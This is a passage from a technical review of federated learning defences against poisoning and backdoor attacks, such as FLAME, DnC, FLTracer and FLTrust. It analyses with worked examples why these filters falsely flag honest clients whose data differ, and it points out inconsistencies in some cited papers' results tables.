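The 4.5% is close to the theoretical 4.9%, but this is partly luck, since the rates for single features range from 0.2% to 3.8%.

The 8.0% FPR without attackers is roughly three times FLTracer's average under attack, 2.67%, which covers many combinations of attack, dataset and model. The direction of greatest variation probably explains some of the gap. When attackers stand out, this direction separates them from honest clients, who cluster together along it. Without attackers, it is the direction in which honest clients differ most. When attackers are rare, nearly every round resembles the test without attackers. At a base rate of 0.1%, an FPR of 8.0% would lower FLTracer's precision from 3.5% to 1.2%.

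### Heavy tails and small rounds

The 1.24% rate holds only if honest clients' values are normally distributed. The MAD measures how tightly the middle half of the clients cluster, but not how far out the rest reach. If the values follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the same cutoff flags 7.7% of honest clients, and four independent tests together flag 27%. If the values are spread evenly between two limits, the cutoff flags none. The false positive rate therefore depends on the shape of the honest distribution as well as the cutoff, so an operator can't set the rate just by choosing a cutoff of 2.5.

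The MAD itself also becomes unreliable in small rounds. With ten clients, it depends on just the fifth and sixth smallest distances from the median. If these happen to be small, the cutoff moves inwards and ordinary clients fall outside it.

The effect can be calculated exactly for three clients. The MAD is the smaller of the two gaps between neighbouring values, and the test flags an outer client if the larger gap is more than 3.7 times the smaller one. For normally distributed values, this happens in 39% of rounds, so the test flags 13% of honest clients instead of 1.24%. The error shrinks as the number of clients in the round grows. If more than half the clients give the same number, the MAD is zero and any client with a different value gets an infinite score, however small the difference.

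General-purpose outlier detectors also compare each update with the rest of the round. *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp, 2025) lists four that a server can apply before averaging. Robust covariance extends the idea of a median-based score to many dimensions. It assumes normally distributed data, fits an ellipse around most of the points and flags any outside it. The local outlier factor compares the density of points around each point with the density around its neighbours. A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the normal points, and an isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random to separate unusual points from the rest.

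### Spectral filtering

DnC also uses the main direction of variation, but it works on whole updates. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the server uses singular value decomposition to find the direction in which the updates vary most, scores each update by how far it lies along that direction, and discards the highest scorers. DnC needs an assumed number of attackers to decide how many to discard, so it partly resembles a quota.

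This filter works when the attackers cause most of the variation. Suppose a model has two parameters. Eight honest clients change only the first, by −4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two attackers each change only the second, by 8. The main direction is then the second parameter, and the filter removes both attackers by discarding the two clients with the highest scores. If the attackers change the second parameter by only 2, the main direction is the first parameter, and the attackers are in the middle of it. The filter then discards the honest clients at −4 and 4 and keeps both attackers.

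In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, DnC's FPR on differing data varied accordingly, averaging around 20% but ranging from 0% to 52% in individual tests. In one of the worst tests, four of the 20 clients in each round were malicious. DnC caught 31% of the attackers and flagged 52% of the honest clients, so it rejected nearly ten clients per round, more than eight of them honest.

Giving the clients similar data cut DnC's average FPR across the 11 untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 from 28% to 6% with AlexNet, an older image classifier, but only from 33% to 28% with ResNet18, a deeper one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that anomalies are harder to find in complex models. DnC always discards some clients, so it rejects honest ones when it cannot find the attackers.

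### Keeping the largest cluster

FLAME compares updates by direction. For every pair, it calculates the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. It then applies HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points lying close together and leaves points in sparse regions ungrouped. FLAME requires a cluster to contain more than half the clients, so there can be at most one. The server keeps the updates in that cluster, shortens any that are too long, averages them and adds random noise to the result. FLAME treats clients outside the cluster as suspect and leaves their updates out of the new global model.

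FLAME can flag an honest client even if other clients agree with it. Suppose all ten clients in a round are honest. Six send updates that point in almost the same direction, three share a second direction, and one points elsewhere. FLAME keeps the six and flags the other four. In principle, it can flag almost half the clients in a round even when all of them are honest.

Zhang and colleagues, whose tests put FLAME's average FPR at 29%, also varied how much the clients' data differed, using one backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 with one attacker among ten clients:

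| Clients' data | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| One class per client | 20% | 32.4% |
| Strongly differing | 67% | 31.1% |
| Mildly differing | 68% | 26.2% |
| Similar | 96% | 26.6% |

FLAME caught the attacker much more often when clients had more similar data, but its false alerts barely fell. At these rates, it flagged between 3.0 and 3.5 of the ten clients per round in all four cases. Even a fairly uniform group has a dense core and a looser edge, so a method that accepts only the core will still flag clients at the edge.

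### A second look at rejected clients

Some newer designs try to recover honest clients after the first test. *FedDLAD* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2025), a defence against backdoors, starts with the connectivity-based outlier factor, which measures the length of the path linking each local model to its nearest neighbours. It puts models with weak links in an untrusted group and the others in a trusted group.

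The server next examines the updates in both groups, one parameter at a time. It finds the first and third quartiles of the clients' values, Q₁ and Q₃, which enclose the middle half. It treats any value below Q₁ − μ(Q₃ − Q₁) or above Q₃ + μ(Q₃ − Q₁) as an outlier and reverses its sign, where μ is a setting. This test is also relative to the other clients' values, and with the conventional μ of 1.5 it would alter 0.7% of normally distributed honest values, or about 1,400 values per client in a model with 199,210 parameters. Reversing an honest value does more damage than dropping it, because +3 becomes −3. Ding and colleagues nevertheless found that reversal suppressed backdoors far better than replacing outliers with zero or the median.

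Finally, the server averages the trusted updates and compares each untrusted update with the result. It "pardons" a preset number of those that point most nearly the same way and includes them in the global model. Ding and colleagues measured what each step added, with 20% of clients malicious. These are averages over three image datasets:

| Steps used | Backdoor success, similar data | Accuracy, similar data | Backdoor success, differing data | Accuracy, differing data |
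|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier factor | 0.4% | 86.2% | 77.3% | 83.0% |
| Outlier factor and quartile test | 0.4% | 86.2% | 3.9% | 83.5% |
| All three | 0.7% | 87.4% | 2.9% | 84.8% |

The pardon raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on similar data and 1.3 on differing data, so the first test had probably excluded useful honest updates in both cases. Ding and colleagues report neither TPR nor FPR, so it is unclear how many honest clients the first test flagged or how many the pardon recovered. The design also favours the rejected clients who most resemble the trusted ones, so an honest client whose update points in a very different direction remains excluded.

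### Comparing detectors when every client is honest

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven existing detectors with its own method, SafeFL, and included runs with no attackers. In the CIFAR-10 runs, 100 clients took part in each of 1,500 rounds. The paper reports detection accuracy, the share of clients that a detector classifies correctly. When every client is honest, the false positive rate (FPR) is 1 minus this accuracy.

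Three of the seven detectors cluster or inspect the models from a single round. They are FLAME; FreqFed, which first converts the models into frequency components; and DeepSight, which examines the models' internal features. Across five image datasets, the reported accuracies imply that they flagged these shares of honest clients:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | FEMNIST | STL-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
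|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 43% | 43% | 39% | 35% | 44% |
| FreqFed | 19% | 16% | 12% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSight | 0% | 3% | 7% | 8% | 2% |

With no attack under way, five of the seven existing detectors flagged at least 18% of honest clients on CIFAR-10. One of the five, FLDetector, compares clients with their own past and flagged 35%. DeepSight, which works within a single round, flagged none, so a single-round detector can avoid most of these false alerts.

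### Faults in the comparison

Errors in the paper make these figures less reliable. In the runs with attackers, 30% of clients were malicious, so detection accuracy should equal 1 − (0.7 × FPR + 0.3 × FNR), where FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of attackers the detector misses. For FLAME under one attack on CIFAR-10, the table lists an FPR of 0.09 and an FNR of 0.28, which would give an accuracy of 0.85. The reported accuracy is 0.78, which matches the formula if the two rates are swapped.

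Another entry, for FLDetector, shows the mistake clearly. It lists an FPR of 1.00, an FNR of 0.00 and an accuracy of 0.70. Those error rates would mean that FLDetector flagged every client, but its accuracy would then be 0.30, because only 30% of clients were malicious. An accuracy of 0.70 means that it flagged nobody, so the FPR and FNR column headings appear to be swapped. The paper's discussion repeats the error when it cites a rate of 0.45 as evidence that DeepSight misclassifies many honest clients. That figure is the share of attackers DeepSight missed, and its FPR in that test was about 16%.

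A second fault is that the accuracies reported for one of SafeFL's two variants don't match its detection rule. This variant flags local models whose error on synthetic data is above the median, which Dou and colleagues write is half of the clients in every round. With no attackers, its accuracy should be about 0.50, but the table gives 0.94 on CIFAR-10. With 30% of clients malicious, even a perfect ranking would flag 20 honest clients in every 100, limiting accuracy to 0.80, but the table gives up to 1.00. Either the experiments used a different rule from the one in the paper, or the figures are wrong.

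SafeFL's results also contain smaller inconsistencies. For one attack, the results for five different numbers of clients are identical to those for five different shares of attackers. One of these settings also appears in the main table, but with a different accuracy for the median variant.

The swapped columns do not affect the runs without attackers, for which the paper reports only accuracy. The impossible results for the median variant are more worrying because they cast doubt on how the experimenters calculated accuracy. FLAME's 43% is the most credible figure in the table, since a rule that keeps just over half the clients could easily produce it, and Zhang and colleagues also found high false positive rates for FLAME. The figures for FreqFed and DeepSight lack such support. The table is good evidence that detectors differ widely when nobody attacks, but weak evidence for ranking them.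 An independent benchmark would be stronger evidence, because the teams led by Zhang, Ding and Dou each compared existing filters with their own detector.

With the columns swapped back, the results also show how attackers affect FLAME's false alerts. Although FLAME has no preset quota, it flagged between 41% and 47% of all clients under five of the six attacks on CIFAR-10, about the same share as without an attack. Many of the flagged clients were malicious, so its FPR was 16% to 28%, compared with 43% when every client was honest. Tests with 30% of clients malicious therefore understate how many honest clients such a filter would flag in a deployment where attackers are rare.

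## How differences in clients' data make honest updates look like outliers

Some honest clients are outliers only by chance, but others are outliers in nearly every round because their data differ from everyone else's.

### Common direction, offset and noise

An honest update is the sum of three parts:

θᵢ = c + bᵢ + εᵢ

The common direction c is the average of the updates that honest clients would compute from all their data. The offset bᵢ is the lasting difference between c and the update client i would compute from all its own data. The sampling noise εᵢ changes from round to round because each client trains on randomly drawn batches of its examples.

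In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) separate the same two kinds of variation, using σ² for the variance of the noise within a client and ζ² for the variance between clients. If each client averages over k batches, the noise variance falls to σ²/k, but ζ² stays the same. They note that when the data are split by class, larger batches do not make the clients' updates any more similar.

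Averaging more data can even make a false alert more likely. Suppose nine clients have no offset and a tenth has an offset of 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the tenth client's median-based score is usually around 1, well below the cutoff of 2.5. If every client uses 100 times as much data per round, the noise's standard deviation falls to 0.1 but the offset stays at 1. The tenth client's score therefore rises to about 10, and the test flags it in nearly every round.

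A benign outlier is an honest client whose unusual data make its update unusual. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) shows that false alerts can fall disproportionately on a few such clients. The paper's detector, FedMAST, compares each update with the rest of the round and with earlier accepted updates. In tests against six backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, with the data divided among 100 clients, five clients sent 6.5% of the honest updates but received 33.2% of the false alerts. FedMAST flagged 69.2% of their updates, compared with 13.5% of honest updates overall.

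Each client took part in about 20 rounds per attack, so chance can't explain a gap that wide. FedMAST's design may explain some of it. One of its tests flags clients whose running score exceeds the 85th percentile of all clients' scores. A running score changes slowly, so the same clients tend to stay above that percentile.

### Where offsets come from

The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) attributes the spread among honest updates to differences in labels, subject matter, device quality, sensor type and participation.

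The effect of missing classes is easy to calculate. The last layer of an image classifier usually has one parameter per class, called a bias, that raises or lowers the predicted probability of that class for every image. With the standard training loss, one step changes the bias by

η × (the class's share of the client's examples − the average probability the model gives it)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Suppose there are ten classes, the untrained model gives each a probability of 10%, and η is 0.1. A client with 10% cats leaves the cat bias alone, a client with no cats lowers it by 0.01, and a client with nothing but cats raises it by 0.09.

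If ten clients each hold a different class, nine of them lower the bias term for cats by 0.01 and the one with cats raises it by 0.09. The average change is zero, which is correct because cats make up 10% of all the data. But a median-based test on that parameter would flag the only client with cats. The same happens with every other class, so each of the ten honest clients is an extreme outlier in one of the ten bias terms.

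Clients with the same mix of labels can still send different updates if, for example, one has a worse camera or its users write differently.

Clients also differ in how much data they have. A small dataset has quirks, and because the client trains on the same few examples every time, those quirks bias its updates consistently instead of averaging out like noise. A larger dataset requires more training steps per pass. With batches of 64, one pass over 640 examples takes 10 steps and one pass over 6,400 takes 100. More steps usually fit the local model more closely to the client's own data, which increases client drift.

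Training settings have a similar effect. In the FedMAST experiments, honest clients made between one and three passes over their data, with learning rates from 0.003 to 0.005. If the steps all pointed the same way, the longest honest update would be five times as long as the shortest, even if both clients had the same amount of data.

Differences in labels may not be the main reason FedMAST kept flagging the same clients. In one run where labels differed strongly between clients, it flagged 83% of the updates from five honest clients and 19% of the other honest updates. The largest class made up 43% of those five clients' data, compared with 46% for clients in general. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the five had broadly ordinary label distributions. However, their figures measure how uneven a client's labels are, not which classes it holds, so a client with many examples of an otherwise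 rare class could still look ordinary.

### Simulating differing data

Researchers often simulate non-IID clients by dividing up a standard dataset. For each class, they draw a set of random shares from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that add up to 1, and give each client its share of the images. A parameter, usually called α, controls how even the shares are. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so 100 clients get 50 images of each class on average. The formula for the Dirichlet distribution gives the following spread:

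| α | Standard deviation around 50 images | Clients with no images of a given class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 150 | about 56% |
| 0.5 | 70 | about 11% |
| 5 | 22 | almost none |
| Infinite | 0 | none |

Zhang and colleagues mostly used 0.5 for FLTracer, and Subramanian and colleagues mostly used 0.9.

This method varies only the labels and, whether or not the researcher wants it, the size of the datasets. At an α of 0.1, clients have 500 images on average, with a standard deviation of about 474. All the images come from the same collection, so no client has a worse camera or an unusual subject. The method divides each class separately, so it doesn't produce groups of similar clients, such as hospitals that use the same scanner. It also leaves out change over time.

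*PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) therefore also tests its defence on FEMNIST, a collection of characters handwritten by about 3,500 people. The clients differ in handwriting, and their datasets are much closer in size. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* recommends varying how much the clients' data differ, rather than testing on a single division of the data.

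Results on simulated clients may not carry over to real ones. In Zhang and colleagues' backdoor tests with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, where the clients were simulated, DnC had an average false positive rate of about 13%. On the HAR motion recordings, where each client is a real person, the average was 33%. The tests also used different models and numbers of attackers, so the real clients' data may not be the only reason for the higher rate.

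### How much of the false positive rate comes from the data

If differing data caused all the false alerts, they would disappear when every client drew its data from the same distribution. Zhang and colleagues' backdoor test on CIFAR-10, already described for FLAME, allows a direct comparison with other detectors. These are the FPRs:

| Clients' data | Multi-Krum | FLAME | DnC | FLTracer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
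| One class per client | 24.78% | 32.44% | 27.78% | 7.67% |
| Mildly differing (α = 5) | 23.33% | 26.22% | 0% | 0% |
| Identical distributions | 23.56% | 26.56% | 0% | 0% |

The table leaves out the 0.5 setting because the paper gives conflicting figures for it. One of the paper's tables appears to swap the false positive rates of DnC and FLTracer.

DnC and FLTracer stopped flagging honest clients once the clients' data differed only mildly. However, FLAME still had 82% of its false alerts when the distributions were identical, and Multi-Krum had 95%. Multi-Krum rejects a fixed number of updates and FLAME keeps only those in a dense cluster, so more uniform data would do little to reduce false alerts from either method.

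A wider set of tests supports the finding for DnC and FLTracer. Zhang and colleagues ran the same 15 combinations of backdoor attack, dataset and model with differing and with similar client data. DnC's average FPR fell from about 19% with differing data to 2.6% with similar data, and FLTracer's fell from 2.4% to 0.02%. However, DnC flagged 24% of honest clients in one of the tests with similar data.

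Even for these two detectors, the effect of similar data depends on the attack. DnC's FPR fell only slightly under untargeted attacks on ResNet18, and FLTracer still raised some false alerts when nobody attacked.

### When malicious updates are more alike than honest ones

Many filters rely on honest clients' updates being the most similar to each other. In a backdoor attack, the attackers' updates can be more similar, because attackers who implant the same backdoor train towards the same goal, while each honest client trains on its own data. A filter that keeps the most similar updates may then keep the attackers' updates and reject honest ones.

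*STAR-FL* (Tabassum and Wu, 2026) builds a defence on this reversal. The server takes each client's update to the last layer, reduces it to two numbers and sorts the clients into two clusters. It treats the cluster whose updates point in more similar directions as potentially malicious. A second test compares each client with its own past.

This rule can also produce false alerts. One of the two clusters will nearly always be more uniform than the other, so the first test flags honest clients even in a round without attackers, possibly more than half of them. The second test could clear them if the server removes only clients that fail both tests, as the paper's text describes, but in the pseudocode the server removes clients that fail either one. Tabassum and Wu do not report a false positive rate, so the effect on honest clients is unknown.

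The main tests used clients with similar data, although the argument for the reversal rests on honest clients being diverse. For non-IID data, the researchers dropped a step that removes updates far from the centre of their cluster, to avoid excluding honest clients. They also observed that malicious updates vary more when clients' data differ, which makes them harder to separate from honest ones. With 30% of clients malicious, the backdoor's success rate on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, rose from 9% at an α of 1 to 20% at an α of 0.5.

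Careful attackers keep their updates within the normal spread of honest ones, but when clients' data differ strongly, even a crude attack may fall within that spread. Ergisi and colleagues measured the distances between updates in one round where three of ten clients had flipped the signs of their updates. One malicious update was closer to an honest client's update than another honest update was.

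### A limit for any defence

A client whose update looks nothing like the others may be malicious, in which case the server should ignore it. But the client may also have rare data, which makes its update especially valuable. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that the server cannot tell these two cases apart, and they derive a limit on what any defence can achieve.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, and nine clients send 0 while a tenth sends 1. The correct average of the honest updates is 0 if the tenth client is malicious and 0.1 if it is honest. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it has to choose one output for both. The safest choice is 0.05, which is off by 0.05 either way, because any other choice is off by more in one of the cases.

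Let δ be the share of clients that may be malicious and ζ² the variance between clients. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that for any training algorithm, there are cases in which the squared length of the final gradient is at least a constant times δζ². The gradient is zero at the best model, so in these cases training stops short of it. More rounds or larger batches do not help, because the limit does not depend on the noise.

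If a malicious update is identical to one that an honest client with unusual data would send, a detector that uses only the updates cannot tell them apart. To flag 90% of such attackers, it has to flag 90% of such honest clients. Lowering the false positive rate for these clients without missing more attackers requires other information, such as the clients' past behaviour.

The limit is a worst case, and Karimireddy and colleagues prove that it does not apply when a single model can fit every honest client's data, as a very large model often can. The honest clients' gradients then shrink towards zero as training proceeds, so the differences between them disappear and attackers become easier to spot. Karimireddy and colleagues consider such a fit realistic for modern neural networks, but it is impossible if clients give conflicting labels to the same inputs.

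The differences may persist long into training. DnC's false positive rate of 28% with one class per client comes from rounds in which the model had already largely finished learning.

### Mixing updates before filtering

Robust aggregation rules can fail when clients' data differ, even if nobody attacks. Suppose about half the clients send −1 and the rest send 1. The average is close to 0, but Krum and the median return either −1 or 1 because no client sent anything in between.

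Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a remedy. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into small buckets, averages each bucket and applies the robust rule to the averages. With buckets of two, about a quarter of the averages in the example would be −1, half would be 0 and a quarter would be 1, so the median would be 0.

They tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 20 honest clients and no attackers. The classes ranged from common to rare. The classifier reached these accuracies:

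| Rule | Similar data | Differing data | Differing data, buckets of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 95.6% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, the models with less than 90% accuracy had learned only the two or three most common digits. Bucketing recovered most of the lost accuracy for the two kinds of median but only about 40% for Krum. Centred clipping lost no accuracy even without bucketing. It shortens updates that lie far from an initial estimate of the average rather than rejecting any client, but the server has to choose a suitable limit.

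Averaging client updates in buckets of size s reduces the variance between honest inputs by a factor of s. However, a single malicious update corrupts its whole bucket, so the malicious share of the inputs can rise by the same factor. If 2 of 20 clients are malicious, they make up 10% of the updates but can corrupt 2 of 10 buckets, or 20%. The server therefore can't use large buckets when it expects many attackers.

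Bucketing also prevents the filter from judging clients individually. If it correctly rejects the two spoilt buckets, it also rejects the two honest clients in them, which is an FPR of 11%. Because the server reshuffles the updates each round, the honest clients rejected this way vary, and a client with unusual data is less likely to be rejected in every round.

### SpectralKrum and ProDiGy

Other defences keep the filter but change what it measures. *SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that honest updates may form several groups when clients' data differ. Krum can then switch between groups from round to round, or pick a malicious update that lies between them.

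Their method assumes that the average updates from successive rounds vary mainly along a few directions. It works as follows:

1. The server stores the combined updates from recent rounds, typically 50, and finds the main directions in which they vary.
2. It describes each new update by its position along those directions and applies Krum's scoring to the positions, keeping n − a − 2 clients.
3. It measures how much of each remaining update lies outside the main directions, and rejects the update if this residual exceeds the 98th percentile of the past residuals.
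4. It averages the rest. If the third step leaves too few, it keeps those with the smallest residuals.

The third step could flag many honest clients. Tripathi and colleagues expect client-specific variation to lie mostly outside the main directions, so the residual includes much of an honest client's offset. The server also sets the cutoff from combined updates, in which different clients' offsets partly cancel out, so an individual honest update would usually have a larger residual than such an average. The second step also uses a quota of a + 2 clients.

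Tripathi and colleagues compared SpectralKrum with eight other defences against seven attacks on CIFAR-10, with an α of 0.1. They describe it as competitive against attacks that push the model in a particular direction, but found little advantage when attackers used false labels or kept their updates within the variation among honest ones. Ordinary Krum averaged 26% to 28% accuracy across the attacks, less than the median.

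Ergisi and colleagues propose a defence, ProDiGy, that scores each client by multiplying two numbers. The first is high if the client's update is close to those of its moderately near neighbours. This number excludes the nearest neighbours, which might be colluding with the client, and the most distant, which might be attackers. The second is high if the client's closest neighbours differ from one another, so a group of nearly identical updates gets a low score. The server assumes a certain number of attackers, drops that many of the lowest-scoring clients, and weights the rest in proportion to their scores.

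Ergisi and colleagues tested ProDiGy on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, three of them malicious. With non-IID data (α = 0.1) and ten training steps per client per round, ProDiGy's lowest accuracy under any of the five attacks was 61.5%, compared with 23.7% for the next best defence. With IID data, the lowest accuracies were 83.4% and 57.8%, so ProDiGy's lead was larger when clients' data differed.

ProDiGy did less well when clients also used momentum, which carries over part of their previous updates to smooth out noise. Against attackers who flipped the signs of their updates, it reached 46.7%, while plain averaging reached 64.0%. Ergisi and colleagues suggest that defences sometimes classify malicious updates as honest when the data differ strongly, whereas averaging favours no direction. With momentum and no attack, ProDiGy reached 66.2% and plain averaging 69.9%.

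Ergisi and colleagues judge ProDiGy by the final model's accuracy, which does not show how many honest clients ProDiGy rejected. Its rule is a quota, so it rejects honest clients even when nobody attacks.

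## What distance from the global model measures

An outlier test compares each client with the others in the same round, while a distance filter compares it with a reference point, usually the global model. A local model that is far from the global model has changed a lot during training. This can also happen when the client is honest, either because its data are unusual or because it trained for longer.

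### Rejecting long updates or shortening them

The simplest distance filter ignores every update longer than some limit M. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) considered it as a defence against attackers who try to replace the global model with a backdoored one. In a round of 30 equally weighted clients, averaging divides each update by 30, so such an attacker has to multiply the malicious change by 30 to compensate, which makes the update long.

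Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows M and stays just below it. Rejecting long updates then stops no more attackers than clipping does, so they tested clipping. But an honest client with a long update loses more to rejection. If M is 3 and the update has length 4, clipping shortens it by a quarter and keeps its direction, while rejection discards the whole update.

Sun and colleagues trained a digit recogniser on the handwriting of 3,383 people, with one attacker in every round. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. Clipping updates to a length of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy, but clipping at 5 did not. The useful limits were therefore close to the length of ordinary honest updates. A server that rejected every update longer than 2 would have flagged up to 10% of honest clients in most rounds. They offer no method for choosing the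 limit.

*Kick Bad Guys Out!* (2023) describes a filter that calculates the limit from the round's own distances. The server measures how far each local model lies from the previous global model, takes the mean and standard deviation of these distances, and removes any model more than λ standard deviations above the mean. The paper gives an upper bound on the probability of flagging an honest client:

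e^(−λ²/2) / (λ√(2π))

At the customary λ of 3, the bound on the false positive rate is about 0.15%. The bound assumes that all honest distances come from one normal distribution. If 95 honest clients instead lie at one distance and five lie at a larger one, those five are 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, whatever the two distances are, and the filter flags all of them. The false positive rate is then 5%, more than 30 times the bound. If the more distant group made up over 10% of the clients, the filter would not flag it, because the group would raise the standard deviation enough to stay within the cutoff.

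### How far an honest client moves

A simplified example of training shows what the distance consists of. Suppose the global model has one parameter, w, and client i's error is (h/2)(w − oᵢ)². The error is lowest at oᵢ, the client's own optimum, and the curvature h determines how steeply it rises as w moves away from oᵢ.

Each training step moves w against the slope of the error, which is h(w − oᵢ). With a learning rate of a, the new value is w − ah(w − oᵢ), so one step multiplies the gap between w and oᵢ by 1 − ah. The client starts from the global model G. After E steps, the remaining gap is (1 − ah)ᴱ times the original one, and the client has covered the rest:

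distance = (1 − (1 − ah)ᴱ) × |G − oᵢ|

This holds when ah is between 0 and 1. If ah is 0.1, one step covers 10% of the gap, ten steps cover 65%, and 50 steps cover more than 99%.

The distance therefore depends on both how unusual a client's data are and how long the client trained. A client with fairly typical data, whose optimum is 1 unit away, moves 0.65 units in ten steps. A client with very unusual data, whose optimum is 5 units away, moves 0.50 units in one step. A distance filter would score the first client as more anomalous.

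The formula has no term for a client's intent. An attacker who puts false labels on the data and then trains normally moves towards an optimum as any other client does, but the false labels have shifted that optimum. An attacker who writes the update directly can choose any distance. The formula is only approximate for real networks, which have many parameters and a curvature that changes during training, but the effect of longer training also appears in practice. *WeiDetect* (Sameera K. M., Vinod P. and colleagues, 2025) notes that client drift on non-IID data is worse when clients make many passes over their data.

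Long local training can distort the global model even when no client is malicious. *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (2020) proves that when clients take different numbers of steps, plain averaging weights each client's error by the number of steps that client takes. Suppose one client has an optimum of 0 and takes one step per round, while another has an optimum of 5 and takes ten. The formula above puts the final model at 4.33 instead of the fair value of 2.5. A limit on distance would reduce this distortion, but so would adjusting each update for the number of steps, which need not exclude any client.

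### Why rejected clients stay rejected

Long updates from unusual data often do no harm, because other clients' updates cancel them out. Suppose 80 honest clients have an optimum of 0, 20 honest clients have an optimum of 5, and each takes ten steps per round. The model settles at 1, the average of the 100 optima. At that point, each of the 80 moves its copy of the model down by 0.65, and each of the 20 moves its copy up by 2.61. The total movements of the two groups are equal and opposite, so the average update is zero.

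*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* (2022) proves a similar result for a quadratic problem. As the number of clients grows, the average drift at the optimum goes to zero, and training then converges as fast when clients' data differ as when they are similar.

Now suppose the server starts rejecting any local model that lies more than twice the median distance from the global model. The median is 0.65, so the cutoff is 1.30 and all 20 clients in the smaller group fail. Only the 80 remain in the average, and the model moves towards them:

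| Round | Global model | Distance of the 80 | Cutoff | Distance of the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.30 | 2.61 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 3.03 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 3.18 |
| Eventually | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 |

The 20 clients' data have not changed, but their distance has grown by a quarter. The cutoff has shrunk because the model now fits the other 80 perfectly, though in practice sampling noise would keep it above zero. An operator reading the record would see a group that looked suspicious from the start and more so every round.

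A fixed cutoff can have the same effect. With a cutoff of 3, the server rejects nobody if the model is at 1, and the model stays there. If the model is at 0, perhaps because the server used a stricter cutoff for a while, the 20 clients are 3.26 away and the server rejects them. Relaxing the cutoff to 3 would not let them back in, although a cutoff of 3 would never have excluded them in the first place. The 20 clients could also end up outside the cutoff by being offline for a few rounds, since the model would move towards the other 80 in the same way.

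Clipping reduces this effect but does not always prevent it. If the server clips every update at a fixed length of 1.30, the 20 clients keep part of their influence and the model settles at 0.5. If the server instead resets the limit each round to twice the median update length, the limit shrinks as the model approaches the other 80 clients, and the model still ends up at 0, but more slowly. *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (2023), which studies clients that exchange updates without a server, also warns that too small a clipping limit reduces the benefit of learning from others.

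*Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (Kamiguchi and Nishio, 2026) presents a filter based on the assumption that bad clients' models move farther from the global model over time. The clients are gateways that monitor the network traffic of smart devices and learn what normal traffic looks like. Some gateways serve infected devices, so their training data include malware traffic. After a warm-up period, the server fits two Gaussian distributions to the distances between the local models and the previous global model. It uses them to sort the clients into a nearer and a farther group, and leaves the farther group out of the average.

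The filter worked well in tests with 100 gateways, about 20 of them contaminated. On IDS2018, one of three traffic datasets, it raised the F1 score (which combines precision and the true positive rate) for detecting malicious traffic from 0.63 to 0.82. A model trained centrally on clean data reached 0.88. All three scores come from the best round of each run. Distance suits this task because the aim is to find unusual data, whether or not anyone at the gateway is malicious.

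But the experimenters divided a single pool of normal traffic among the clean gateways, so gateways stood out mainly because of contamination. They leave gateways with differing normal traffic to future work. A clean gateway in an unusual factory might also drift away from the global model round after round, as the 20 clients did. The filter also cannot return a single group, so it can leave out clean gateways even when none is infected.

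### Agreement with a model the server trains

The server can avoid relying on the clients for its reference point by training on data of its own. In *FLTrust* (2020), the server's small clean dataset, called the root dataset, has 100 examples by default. Each round works as follows:

1. The server trains the global model on the root dataset and so obtains an update of its own.
2. It calculates the cosine similarity between each client's update and its own. This is the client's trust score, but any negative value becomes zero.
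3. It rescales every client update to the length of its own update.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

Suppose the server's update is (1, 0). A client that sends (3, 4) has a cosine similarity of 0.6, so the server shortens the client's update to (0.6, 0.8) and gives it a weight of 0.6. A client that sends (−0.1, 1) gets a weight of zero, because its update makes slightly more than a right angle with the server's. The original length of an update does not affect the result, so this method does not penalise a client merely for training longer. It also lengthens short updates, on the assumption that they are more likely to be honest.

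A score of zero has the same effect as rejection, so Dou and colleagues classify FLTrust as a detector that accepts a client if its model aligns positively with the server's. FLTrust can reject honest clients even when the root dataset is perfectly representative. In the example with 100 clients, representative data would have an optimum of 1. If the global model is at 0.5, the server's update points upwards, but the 80 clients with an optimum of 0 send updates that point downwards, so they all get a score of zero. The model still reaches 1, so the rejections do no lasting damage in this example, but they are not evidence of whether the clients are honest.

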